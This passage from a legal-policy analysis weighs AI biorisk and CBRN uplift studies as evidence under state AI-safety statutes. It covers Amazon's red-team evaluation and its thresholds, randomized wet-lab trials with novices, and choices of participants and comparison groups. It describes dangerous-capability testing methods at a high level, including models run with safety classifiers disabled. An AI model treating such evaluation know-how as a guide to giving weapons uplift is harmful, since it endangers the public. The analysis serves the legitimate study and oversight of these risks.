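That conclusion depends on accepting 10 percent as enough. If a majority of ratings had to be expert-level, only chemical and radiological weapons would meet the threshold. The 19 percent figure for biological weapons is probably not due to chance, since the 95 percent interval would run from about 12 to 28 percent if each of the 94 plans had one rating. But a developer could fairly say that an adviser who reaches expert level one time in five isn't an expert, especially if the person asking can't tell which time it is. The state would answer that the statutory test is whether the model provides expert-level assistance, not whether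 it always does, and that an attacker can keep asking.

If a court instead decides that assistance must make the recipient's work materially better to count as expert-level, only the radiological results would pass. That test is less demanding than the performance reading set out earlier, which requires a novice with the model to do as well as an expert. A plan can improve by one point on an 11-point scale and still be far worse than an expert's, so even the radiological results don't establish expert performance. However, Amazon's list of follow-up work includes finding out why the model "helped users reach expert-level plans in calibration test" for nuclear weapons. If those plans were as good as an expert's, the nuclear results might satisfy the performance reading despite failing Amazon's rule on uplift.

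Under the quality reading, the lack of uplift would still matter because the state would have to prove the other elements. In a chemical case, the developer would argue that its model couldn't materially contribute to mass casualties if people with the internet alone planned just as well. The group averages would support the developer, so the state would need evidence about particular users or steps. In a radiological case, the averages would support the state. The choice of reading therefore decides whether the chemical, biological and nuclear claims fail immediately or go on to a dispute about causation, which the state could easily lose.

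Like OpenAI's "High", Amazon's threshold is narrower than the statutory definition in who the model must help and with what. A model meets it only by helping non-experts both produce and deploy a weapon. A model below the threshold could therefore still pose a catastrophic risk as the statutes define it.

The requirement to improve both creation and revision is especially hard to defend as a reading of the law. An attacker who gets a much better plan by starting with the model has received help, whether or not the model would also have improved a plan he already had. Amazon's scientific reason for the requirement is that a result that appears in both comparisons is less likely to be noise. That is sensible for a company deciding where to spend its effort, but it would be a poor reason for a court to disregard strong evidence from one comparison. The rule can hide effects like the one in the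 chemical results, where the model improved the operational side of plans that people had already written, by an amount that Amazon says approached its material threshold. Operational advice can be assistance in releasing a weapon even if the chemistry is no better.

### Problems with the pass marks

Amazon chose thresholds of 10 percent for expert-level instruction and 70 percent for interactive instruction after discussions with its experts. Setting them in advance doesn't make them right, and a lawyer could ask why 10 percent was better than 5 or 25. The nuclear result, at 26 percent, would barely have exceeded a 25 percent threshold. The lawyer would also ask for a dated copy of the criteria.

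The study also used the word "expert" inconsistently. Its rating scale put a doctoral student below expert level, but someone at an advanced stage of a doctorate in the right field could serve as one of its technical experts. If a court used the looser definition, some "near expert" ratings would count as expert-level, so the expert-level percentages could rise but not fall.

Amazon is also unclear about what the experts rated. It says in one sentence that they applied the expertise scale to each plan, and in the next that they applied it to sampled conversations. A plan mixes the model's advice with the participant's own work, so rating plans measures the advice only indirectly. Rating conversations would be more direct, but the experts would then have known they were judging a model. Blinding therefore supports the uplift scores more than the expert-level percentages.

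The revision comparison has a different weakness. The revision group had four more hours with their plans as well as the model, and no group spent those hours revising with the internet alone, so some of any improvement could have come from the extra time. This would tend to exaggerate the model's uplift, which makes a positive result less convincing and a negative result more convincing.

The reliability marks are the least persuasive because they compare experts' guesses about written plans with the outcomes of real plots, and the two don't match well. Technical graders gave the average chemical plan an 11 percent chance of delivering the weapon and the same chance of causing mass casualties, as if nearly every delivered weapon would harm 100 people. In the historical record, only 11 of the 214 plots that led to the use of an agent, about 5 percent, caused that many casualties.

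The method also gives the lowest delivery mark to radiological weapons, because so few real plots succeeded. Radiological plans passed with an estimated 23 percent chance of delivery but would have failed against the biological mark of 26 percent. No radiological plot in the database had harmed 100 people, so Amazon based the 2 percent casualty mark on a single case with 50 casualties. The nuclear mark has a different bias. Thefts that nobody notices never enter the data, so the true success rate may be higher than 17 percent. None of these marks measures uplift, since Amazon didn't require the chance of success to be higher with the model than without it. For a court, the estimates are better evidence of how plans compare than of how often an attack would work.

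### The radiological result and Amazon's account of it

The results table marks the radiological plans as showing material uplift, which should mean that the model helped with both creating and revising plans. But the text reports significant radiological uplift only in creating plans, on technical measures, and the top recommendation is to investigate why the model provided "generative" uplift. Perhaps the revised plans also passed and Amazon didn't think it worth repeating. If the revised plans didn't pass, no type of weapon met the company's own rule. The state could still use the result, because the statute doesn't require a model to help with revision, but its expert would have to explain the discrepancy under cross-examination.

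Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) apparently describe the same study in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, although they give the number of participants as nearly 800. They report meaningful uplift for radiological weapons but say that the model "remains below the overall CBRN threshold" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). That is hard to reconcile with the July results, in which the radiological plans passed every rule. Amazon's framework refers to "a CBRN weapon", so one type should be enough to cross the threshold, and there is no obvious reason to average a radiological pass with three failures.

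If the model's training exceeded the laws' computing threshold, an attorney general could ask whether the word "overall" misled the public. Amazon would have a good defense, because the next sentence discloses the radiological uplift and the one after describes additional safeguards. Its framework also lets it release a model that has crossed the framework's threshold once appropriate safeguards are in place. Because a company can publish an unfavorable result and a reassuring conclusion in the same paragraph, as Amazon did, a regulator should ask for the results by type of weapon.

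The two accounts also leave unclear how well protected the model was during the study. Krishna and colleagues say the chemical, biological and nuclear results confirmed that Amazon's existing safety systems were effective, which suggests that those systems were running. But according to the July account, the results should not be taken to describe the deployed model, which suggests that the tested version was less protected. If the model was refusing biological questions, its low biological scores may understate what it could do, as with Beam.

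Amazon reports that it then trained the model on examples targeting the radiological problem and updated its content filters. In one sentence, without scores, it says the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested under the same criteria. Repeating the full study would have been a large undertaking, so a regulator would want to know whether new participants wrote new plans. A sound retest would be good evidence that the remaining risk from Amazon's own service was low, but weaker evidence about a stolen copy, which would keep the new training but not the filters.

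Some of the paper's other discrepancies are probably harmless. It lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, which makes 78, but later gives the total as 67. The 11 radiological and 11 nuclear experts were largely the same people, and counting them once gives 67. The published group sizes add up to 531 participants rather than 527, a difference too small to affect the results. The larger gap, between 527 and nearly 800, may reflect people whose plans the organizers couldn't use. If so, a court would want to know how many left each group and why.

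Amazon chose the threshold, supplied the model and published the results, so the study is less independent than Nemesys's involvement might suggest. Both laws require large developers to summarize how much third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but AGORA's copy of SB 53 has no test of those evaluators' independence. Still, Amazon published a result that counted against its own model, and the state could use that result without defending the company's motives.

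## Laboratory trials

In a laboratory trial, participants do the work themselves with harmless materials, and researchers test what they produce. Experts who grade a written plan have to guess whether it would work, because nobody tries it. Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, and very few exist. Only one is large enough to support more than a tentative conclusion. On its main measure, novices with AI models did no better than novices with the internet alone.

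*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported on 153 people who spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of its authors work for Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology.

### Eight weeks at the bench

The participants were adults from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences, so many knew some biology. Everyone first took a four-hour class in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use language models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet.

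The first group could use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, with the safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) switched off. Firewalls blocked the second group's access to chatbots and AI-written search summaries. Four of its members later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change any conclusion.

The trial had five tasks, which together resemble the laboratory work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in which participants measured tiny volumes of liquid. The next three, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. The fifth was measuring an amount of RNA. For each task the organizers stated a goal but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from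 a list that included things they didn't need. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could try as often as they liked, but they couldn't ask another person for help.

Two couriers collected both groups' samples and shuffled them, so the staff who tested them didn't know which group each sample came from. The team registered the trial before participants started work, and registered its detailed analysis plan before learning who was in which group. After the trial ended, the team cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little material to reach it. A lawyer would certainly ask about this change, but the team still didn't know who was in which group, so it couldn't have chosen the new mark to favor one group.

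### What people finished

The registered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The P value was 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to them about three times in four. Moving one success from the internet group to the model group would have given the model group the higher rate.

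| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

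Accounts of the trial disagree about whether models significantly improved performance in cell culture (growing cells). Among all participants assigned to a group, the P value was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 percent of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5 percent of those without, and the P value was 0.025. The paper's abstract gives only the 0.059 result, but its discussion says without qualification that access to models improved performance on this task.

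The first figure is safer to cite because it counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. The second leaves out people who dropped out, which can unbalance the groups. It is also weaker than it looks. Both P values come from one-sided tests, which check only whether models helped, and a two-sided test would put the second at about 0.05. The team also didn't correct for testing several tasks. A standard correction for the four it registered would require a one-sided P value below 0.0125.

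The evidence that models made people faster at growing cells is firmer. Across all participants and the full trial, the group with models succeeded about six days earlier on average (two-sided P = 0.02, interval roughly one to 11 days). This was one of six comparisons of speed, which the plan treated as exploratory, so it isn't conclusive either. An expert witness could fairly say that models probably helped novices grow cells, and that the evidence is clearer for speed than for success.

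### The pooled estimate and the smaller steps

Too few people finished the harder tasks for separate comparisons to show much. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together, treating them as related, so that success at growing cells also informs the estimate for producing the virus. They estimated that AI models multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability of some benefit.

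The estimate for the whole core sequence is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, though summaries can make the 1.4 figure sound like that estimate. The sequence estimate is above 1 even though fewer people with models than without finished, because the analysis also uses results from tasks on which people with models did better. A developer would object that nobody registered this analysis in advance. The state could reply that the registered comparison had little chance of detecting an effect with nine completions among 153 people. The pooled figures still give a rough ceiling, since they suggest that mid-2025 models didn't triple the success of people like the participants.

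The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site gives the count as 16 of 17 in its summary, presumably because it divides the tasks differently.) Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so an early lead carries forward and the 21 results are not independent. An analysis that accounts for the order of the steps puts the probability that models helped people get further at 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task.

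### Three smaller pieces of evidence

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, ran a pilot with ten of its employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Each participant had up to two attempts at a three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five people had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

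On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it completed all three days. After two attempts, the totals were four and three. But the study's methods define success as detection of the intended product in the final laboratory test, and only three people with the model and two without it met that standard. If the model had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favor half the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the results as consistent with uplift but don't claim to have demonstrated it.

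Anthropic ran an even smaller study in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. A trial in which nearly everyone succeeds can't reveal much uplift, because there is little room for improvement. The eight-week trial had the opposite problem, since few participants succeeded at its harder tasks.

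The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the strongest claim. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". It also reports that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists laboratory troubleshooting among the areas where models now outperform such experts. A study that compared a model's advice with a specialist's on the same failed experiment would come close to directly testing the quality reading, under which the advice must be as good as an expert's. A court would want to see the participants, the comparison group and the scores before relying on a one-sentence claim. Hong and colleagues cite the institute's report among laboratory studies that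 were very small, short or both.

No published laboratory trial appears to have used models released in 2026 or tested trained scientists. The existing trials cover only biology, so there is no comparable laboratory evidence on chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Why the bench results fell short of the test scores

In the knowledge tests, models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16. In the eight-week trial, the best comparable result was for growing cells, where models multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. Models produced no visible gain on the full core sequence. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so a difference in model generations explains little of this gap.

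This is partly because laboratory work is a manual skill. Someone can know that cells should look healthy without recognizing healthy cells under a microscope. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense if people needed to watch someone do the work. But hands-on skill can't have been the whole difficulty, since more than half of the internet-only group grew cells without a teacher. Anthropic similarly concluded from its pilot that unwritten know-how may be less of a barrier than many people think.

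The models also gave bad advice, which mattered most for assembling DNA. They gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. In that task, participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but they requested the right materials at about the same rate.

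Many participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to describe a failed experiment, and some hardly used the models at all. The data provide only weak evidence that better use would have improved results. Heavier users were somewhat more likely to succeed at growing cells, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and people who uploaded more images weren't more likely to succeed. Skill in questioning a model may matter more than time spent with it, but the trial didn't measure that skill directly. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

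The 53-day trial also left participants little time to produce the virus, which they could start only after they had grown cells successfully. Half of the group with models had reached that point by about day 31, and half of the internet-only group by about day 45. With another two months, the model group's head start might have led to more completed sequences, or the internet-only group might have caught up. An attacker would face no eight-week deadline and could study in the evenings, which the trial's rules prohibited.

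The low completion rates surprised the team. It had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet-only group and 40.4 percent of the group with models to complete the core sequence. Without models, 55 percent of participants succeeded at growing cells, close to the forecast of 53 percent, but only 18 percent succeeded at assembling DNA, against a forecast of 58.5 percent. Because so few participants completed the sequence, their progress through the smaller steps is also worth reporting.

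The test scores could still be right, but a test question describes the problem clearly, and a beginner at a bench often can't. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly argues that models soon master tests designed to measure practical laboratory skill, but that these tests leave out many complications of real work. The trial gives a court good reason to distrust any expert who converts a test score directly into an estimate of what someone could make.

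### What specialists expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 12 percent of participants would complete the core sequence with the internet alone and 27 percent with models. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, were closest, at about 8 and 16 percent.

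These errors matter in litigation because an expert witness may have to estimate what a novice could have done with or without a model. The virologists overestimated novices the most, even though they knew the work far better than the superforecasters did. Their median is noisy, since there were only 17 of them. A judge would have reason to prefer trial data, even from an imperfect trial, to a virologist's unaided opinion of what novices can do.

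The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The forecasters put the risk at 0.7 percent if a later trial were to find that 25 percent of participants succeeded with models and 5 percent without.

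That figure is one of the few things connecting a laboratory result to casualties. It summarizes opinions about an event far larger than the statutory minimum, and the forecasters were counting accidental releases as well as attacks. It may support the claim that informed people regard bench results as relevant to catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't support a claim that any particular model doubled that risk.

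### How long the results stay useful

The group with access to models received GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 in its last week, so most of the work relied on older systems. Luca Righetti, one of the study's senior authors, discussed the trial in an essay published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He notes that developers launched four new frontier models during the trial. The models were at least six months old when the paper came out in February 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

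A finding of uplift is more likely to hold for later models than a finding of no uplift. If a mid-2025 model helped people grow cells faster, a more capable successor with similar safeguards probably does too. If a mid-2025 model failed to help people assemble DNA because it gave them made-up sequences, a successor may no longer make that mistake, and only a new test would show whether it does. An attorney general could therefore still use the 2025 trial's positive results against a newer model, with some care, but the negative results would give a developer little support.

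Suppose a developer releases a model in 2027 and says in its published risk summary that "independent laboratory research has found no significant uplift". The sentence accurately describes the trial's main result, but readers would naturally assume it was about the new model. A developer that knew the trial used models two years older would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable. Adding the date and names of the models tested would fix most of this problem.

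The results for the internet-only group should stay useful longer, because they don't depend on any model. Righetti argues in the essay that the trial settled a disagreement about how much novices can do without AI. If 20 percent of participants in a later trial completed the same tasks with a new model, researchers could compare that with the 6.6 percent in this trial's internet-only group, but they would need a new internet-only group to be confident of the difference.

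Righetti wants large trials about every six months, alongside the quicker tests that companies run at each release. The first large trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, although he thinks later ones could go faster. A company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so a regulator can't reasonably expect a full laboratory trial of every model. But it could expect a developer to say which trial it relies on and why the result still applies. Righetti's schedule assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial gives a worrying result. He acknowledges that this fails when a release can't be reversed, for example because people have already downloaded the model.

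Forecasters who had seen the 2025 results predicted that 7 percent of the group with models would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that progress on knowledge tests has been faster than most forecasts, so these predictions may be too low. But their forecasters had overestimated the bench result the first time and may have corrected for that.

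### A good instructor with a failing student

Under the performance reading, which requires a novice to do as well as an expert, the failure of 95 percent of people with the models gives a developer a strong argument that the models didn't provide expert-level assistance. That conclusion doesn't follow under the quality reading, because a novice can get expert-level help and still fail. For example, a beginner who took eight weeks of lessons by text message from a superb violin teacher might still be unable to play a concerto.

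The teacher analogy supports the state only up to a point. One pupil's failure is weak evidence about a teacher, but there is reason to doubt the teaching when nearly a whole class fails and a similar class with no teacher does just as well. The novices' failures are likewise some evidence against the quality of the help. The strength of that evidence depends on how the same novices would have done with a human expert advising them, and no one in the trial had that help.

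The conversations with the models are better evidence than the completion rates because they show what the models advised. On the DNA task, they count against the models, which kept supplying wrong sequences. That isn't expert-level help, however hard the participant worked. The instructions for growing cells seem to have been sound, and specialists could read them to judge whether they matched what a specialist would give. The same models could therefore be at an expert's level on one task and below it on another, which an average across tasks would hide.

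In early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, a mistake no competent person in the room would have made. The problem seemed to go away with the text-based o1 model that the team used for the reported results. However, people said its answers were often too detailed and that sifting through them slowed the experiments.

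One result of the eight-week trial comes close to meeting the performance reading. The team lowered the pass mark for producing the virus to match what its own staff could achieve. Fourteen people with models reached the new mark, which suggests that a few beginners performed about as well as trained staff on one task. But nine people without models also reached it, so the result doesn't show that the models supplied the expertise.

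### Making a harmless thing as evidence about making a weapon

A completed laboratory task comes closer than any other endpoint in uplift studies to the statutory word "creation", because the participant has made something and an instrument confirms it.

Passing the trial is still far from making a weapon. The organizers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, both of which an attacker would have to find without attracting attention. The tasks were separate exercises, so even someone who passed them all hadn't made a product from start to finish. Active Site notes that the virus it used is generally simpler to make than influenza. These simplifications mostly made the trial easier than a real attempt, so success in it proves less than it seems to, but the ban on outside help and the short schedule made it harder.

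Because help with a single step can count as assistance, the state could rely on faster cell culture alone if growing cells were a necessary step for the weapon. The developer would answer that medical researchers grow cells every day, and that saving six days on a common procedure isn't a material contribution to mass casualties. The developer would probably win that argument on the 2025 results. The argument would be much harder to win if a future trial showed that models doubled or tripled completion of the full sequence.

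The internet-only group's results are also evidence on the public-information exclusion, and in this trial they favor developers. People with search engines, papers and videos finished the core sequence about as often as people who also had models, so there is little sign that the models supplied anything decisive that wasn't already public. This evidence is indirect, because the exclusion depends on whether information was publicly accessible, while the trial measured whether people completed the tasks. People with models progressed faster, which suggests that the models helped somewhat by sorting and explaining the available information.

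*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an Effective Altruism Forum critique of the trial, argues that novices are the wrong people to study because models will make experts dangerous first. The statutes cover help to anyone, so a developer can't answer a claim about trained users by pointing to beginners who failed. Righetti likewise says that the trial directly addressed only one threat, novices doing laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do, and that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run.

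Laboratory trials therefore provide evidence most directly on creation. The internet-only group provides evidence on the public-information exclusion, and the evidence on "expert-level" comes mainly from the records of what the models told people. A large effect gives some support to an argument about material contribution, but the effect wasn't large in 2025. The trials provide no direct evidence about release or the number of casualties.

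## Which participants and comparison groups fit the statutory words

The laboratory trials recruited beginners, but the weapons clause in AGORA's copy of SB 53 doesn't specify who receives the assistance. A teenager, a chemist with a doctorate and a foreign weapons laboratory would all count as recipients. The main exception is risk from the federal government's lawful activity, which the definition excludes.

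Neither side can therefore dismiss a study just because its participants had too much or too little training. But the participants' training affects which element of the definition a result supports, and the comparison group affects whether the result is evidence about the public-information exclusion.

### Stand-ins for an attacker

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. (RCTs are randomized controlled trials. RAND published an earlier version as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026).) Researchers who want to know what attackers could do can't recruit attackers, so they have to study students, professionals or subject specialists, whose motives and constraints differ. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect most laboratory uplift studies to use college students, who tend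 to be motivated and to know AI systems already.

A large prize for finishing gives every volunteer a reason to persist, but it also gives the internet-only group a reason to consult a chatbot in secret.

Participants' experience with chatbots matters, as does their scientific training. One interviewee expected little uplift in someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. The statutes cover foreseeable risks, and this kind of improvement is easy to foresee, so a trial of first-time users could miss a risk they cover.

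The task in a study is also a stand-in for the real one. An interviewee who was designing simulated cyberattacks worried that if the setting isn't realistic, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Researchers also have to narrow a task to something they can study, and finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on others. This favors the state, because the statutes cover creation or release by any route. A positive result on one route can support the state's case, while a developer would need negative results on every plausible route.

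### Novices or trained scientists

The case for studying novices is that a model could give them abilities they lack, and there are many of them. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if able to. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but probably nobody among 200,000 biologists with doctorates. Even if each biologist were a hundred times as likely to succeed, most of the danger would come from novices.

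Amazon studied a narrow range of novices. For its chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, participants had to have completed at least one relevant college-level course but not a degree in the field. For the nuclear scenario, Amazon set no minimum and allowed at most two courses. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) explain these limits in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They argue that people with no training couldn't turn a model's guidance into action, and that people with more training could already plan an attack, so including them would inflate the measured effect. They add that most companies' frameworks focus on people who couldn't otherwise pose a credible threat.

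There is little evidence for the minimum. The large gains that Zhang and colleagues found on written tests came mostly from people without science backgrounds, and more than half of the internet-only group in the eight-week laboratory trial grew cells without a teacher. Hong and colleagues also found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed how much models helped with that task (P = 0.27), although few of their participants had much experience.

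The argument about inflated effects is weak for a randomized study. Skilled people would be in both groups, so their skill would raise both groups' scores and largely cancel out of the difference. They could even hide uplift if they scored near the maximum without the model. The argument about frameworks is sound for a company applying its own threshold, but the statutes have no such limit. If a model lets a trained chemist finish a weapon that she would otherwise have abandoned, it has still assisted her.

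Trained people start closer to success. They may need help with only one or two steps, they know what to ask, and they are more likely to notice a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why their novices gained little while other researchers have reported successful collaborations between AI and trained scientists. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more than students, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Critics of novice trials add that trained people will probably get dangerous help first, so anyone who waits for novices to succeed will notice the danger late.

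Past attackers have also included trained scientists. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate training in chemistry and biology. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher at a US Army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they are reason to doubt any calculation that assumes dangerous intent is equally common among trained and untrained people and that training multiplies the chance of success by only a hundred.

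Scientists are harder to study because they differ so much in experience. A researcher three years past her doctorate and a professor with twenty years at the bench are both experts, and randomly assigning a dozen such people can easily leave one group stronger. A crossover design reduces this problem by comparing each scientist with herself. Each does one task with the internet alone and a matched task with both the internet and the model, and half of them use the model first. But the two tasks have to be equally hard, and a scientist who uses the model first may learn something from it that helps her with the second task.

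A court doesn't have to decide which population is more dangerous, because each provides evidence on different elements.

| Participants | What they help most to prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People with no training | Material contribution, if many more people could attempt an attack; "expert-level" on the performance reading | They may fail for lack of manual skill even if the advice is good |
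| People with some coursework | The same elements, and breaches of frameworks whose thresholds concern this group | Results may not hold for people with more or less training |
| Doctoral-level scientists | "Expert-level" on the quality reading; material contribution; that the help was not already public | Some would have succeeded anyway |
| Mixed teams | Creation and release together, at the statutory scale of harm | The model's help is hard to separate from a teammate's |

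Scientists are useful for applying the public-information exclusion because they know the literature. If biologists with doctorates search online for several days and can't find certain guidance, it is less likely to be public than if a beginner can't find it. Scientists can also judge whether the advice was good, which is useful for the quality reading.

Mixed teams are the most realistic participants for studying a large attack, which takes several kinds of skill. Romero-Severson and colleagues also consider it important to understand uplift to groups and institutions. But each team counts as one result, so Anthropic's biology trial with five teams of three had five data points. Researchers would also need similar teams without the model for comparison, because a biologist may have learned from a security expert on her team what she seems to have learned from the chatbot.

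### The internet-only group and public information

An internet-only group comes closest to the comparison in the public-information exclusion, but only if the group has no access to a foundation model. That is becoming difficult to arrange because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that these summaries and other AI-written material online can influence the comparison group. The two largest biology studies with novices both took steps to exclude the summaries.

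Participants can also cheat. People in an uplift study's comparison group can go home and open a chatbot, whereas those in a drug trial probably can't get the drug, as one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out. Researchers can hand out restricted laptops, keep the two groups apart, and offer an amnesty at the end so that participants admit to breaking the rules.

If the models help at all, this contamination makes the internet look more useful than it is and lowers the measured uplift. A developer that relies on a finding of no uplift should therefore have to show that its comparison group was uncontaminated. If a study finds uplift despite contamination, the true effect was probably larger, so the developer gains little by pointing out the contamination.

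AI-written web pages are a harder legal problem. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to draft a laboratory guide and posts it on a website. A developer would argue that the source is the website, which anyone can read. The state would reply that the information came from a foundation model, and that developers shouldn't be able to create a defense by filling the web with their models' output. The state's reading fits the purpose of the exclusion better, but the developer's is a natural use of the word "source", and nobody can reliably tell which pages a chatbot wrote.

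Researchers also have to decide what else the internet-only group may do. In the eight-week trial, participants could read discussion forums but couldn't post questions or email anyone. Critics of this rule object that a real attacker would make up a plausible story to get a professor's help. That is a good objection if the study is about material contribution, which depends partly on what the attacker could have done without the model. The rule is better suited to the exclusion for publicly accessible information, because anyone can read a forum post, while a professor's reply to an email is private.

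Even a clean internet-only group can't settle whether the exclusion applies, because information can be accessible without any participant finding it. Amazon gave people six hours to write a plan. A fact that the model supplied and none of them found might still have been in a well-known textbook. An internet-only group that does as well as the model group may also have used a different method, so its success doesn't show that the model's advice was public.

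A separate search after the study would address this more directly. Specialists would search public sources for the pieces of advice that helped participants most, without the participants' deadline. Suppose there are 40 pieces, and the specialists find 28 of them each in a single public source. For another nine, they find the underlying facts scattered across many papers. They can't find the last three. The exclusion probably covers the 28 and not the three, although a failed search can't prove that no source exists. The other nine would be open to dispute, because the model may have contributed a selection and ordering that no single source offers.

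Researchers could also add a group that gets a folder of the best public sources at the start. If people with the model still do better than people with the folder, the model probably gave them something beyond what the sources contain, such as an explanation of why their own attempt failed. If the two groups do equally well, the model mainly helped by finding the sources. Zhang and colleagues came close to this design on one virology task. Everyone received the key paper, and the models made no visible difference.

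### Experts, other models, and models working alone

Under the performance reading, a study needs results from unaided experts, because an internet-only group can't show how well an expert performs. The comparison is fair only if the experts do the same task under similar conditions. In the knowledge tests that Zhang and colleagues used, the experts had less time than the novices and couldn't consult colleagues. Specialists often consult colleagues, so forbidding it may set the expert baseline too low. A study also needs novices without the model, because some of them might match the experts without its help.

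If novices using a model match unaided experts, that is strong evidence of expert-level assistance under the performance reading. It is also reasonable evidence under the quality reading, because poor advice seems unlikely to produce expert results.

A comparison with another AI model can't show that the information was available elsewhere in the sense the exclusion requires, because the other model is also a foundation model. Suppose 20 percent of novices finish a task with the internet alone, 45 percent with last year's model and 48 percent with a new one. A developer could accurately report that the new model adds 3 percentage points to what is already on the market, but the relevant gap for the exclusion is the 28 points between the new model and the internet. According to Gupta and colleagues, Meta's framework includes existing AI in its baseline along with textbooks and the internet.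 A company that uses such a baseline can follow its framework and still report much less uplift than the statutory comparison would show.

The developer could still use the 3-point figure to dispute material contribution, by arguing that an attacker would otherwise have used last year's model. This argument has some force when the older model is free to download and nobody can withdraw it. But if it always worked, every developer could point to another developer's model and none would be responsible, which would defeat much of the purpose of excluding foundation models as sources. A court would probably give the argument some weight when deciding how much the new model adds to the risk, but none when deciding whether the information was public.

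Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues let participants switch between different companies' models. This is realistic and shows what people could do with the models available at the time. But the statutory definition concerns the risk from one developer's activities with a frontier model. If a participant took a plan from one company's model and corrected it with another's, the result doesn't show how much each model contributed. An attorney general suing a single company would need the conversation logs or a trial of that company's model alone.

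Tests of a model working alone are relevant to the quality reading because there is no user to ignore or misunderstand the answers. But researchers may word the questions far better than a novice would, so a high score shows only that the model can give expert-level answers. A trial with people shows how often users get such answers.

### Comparing the model with a human adviser

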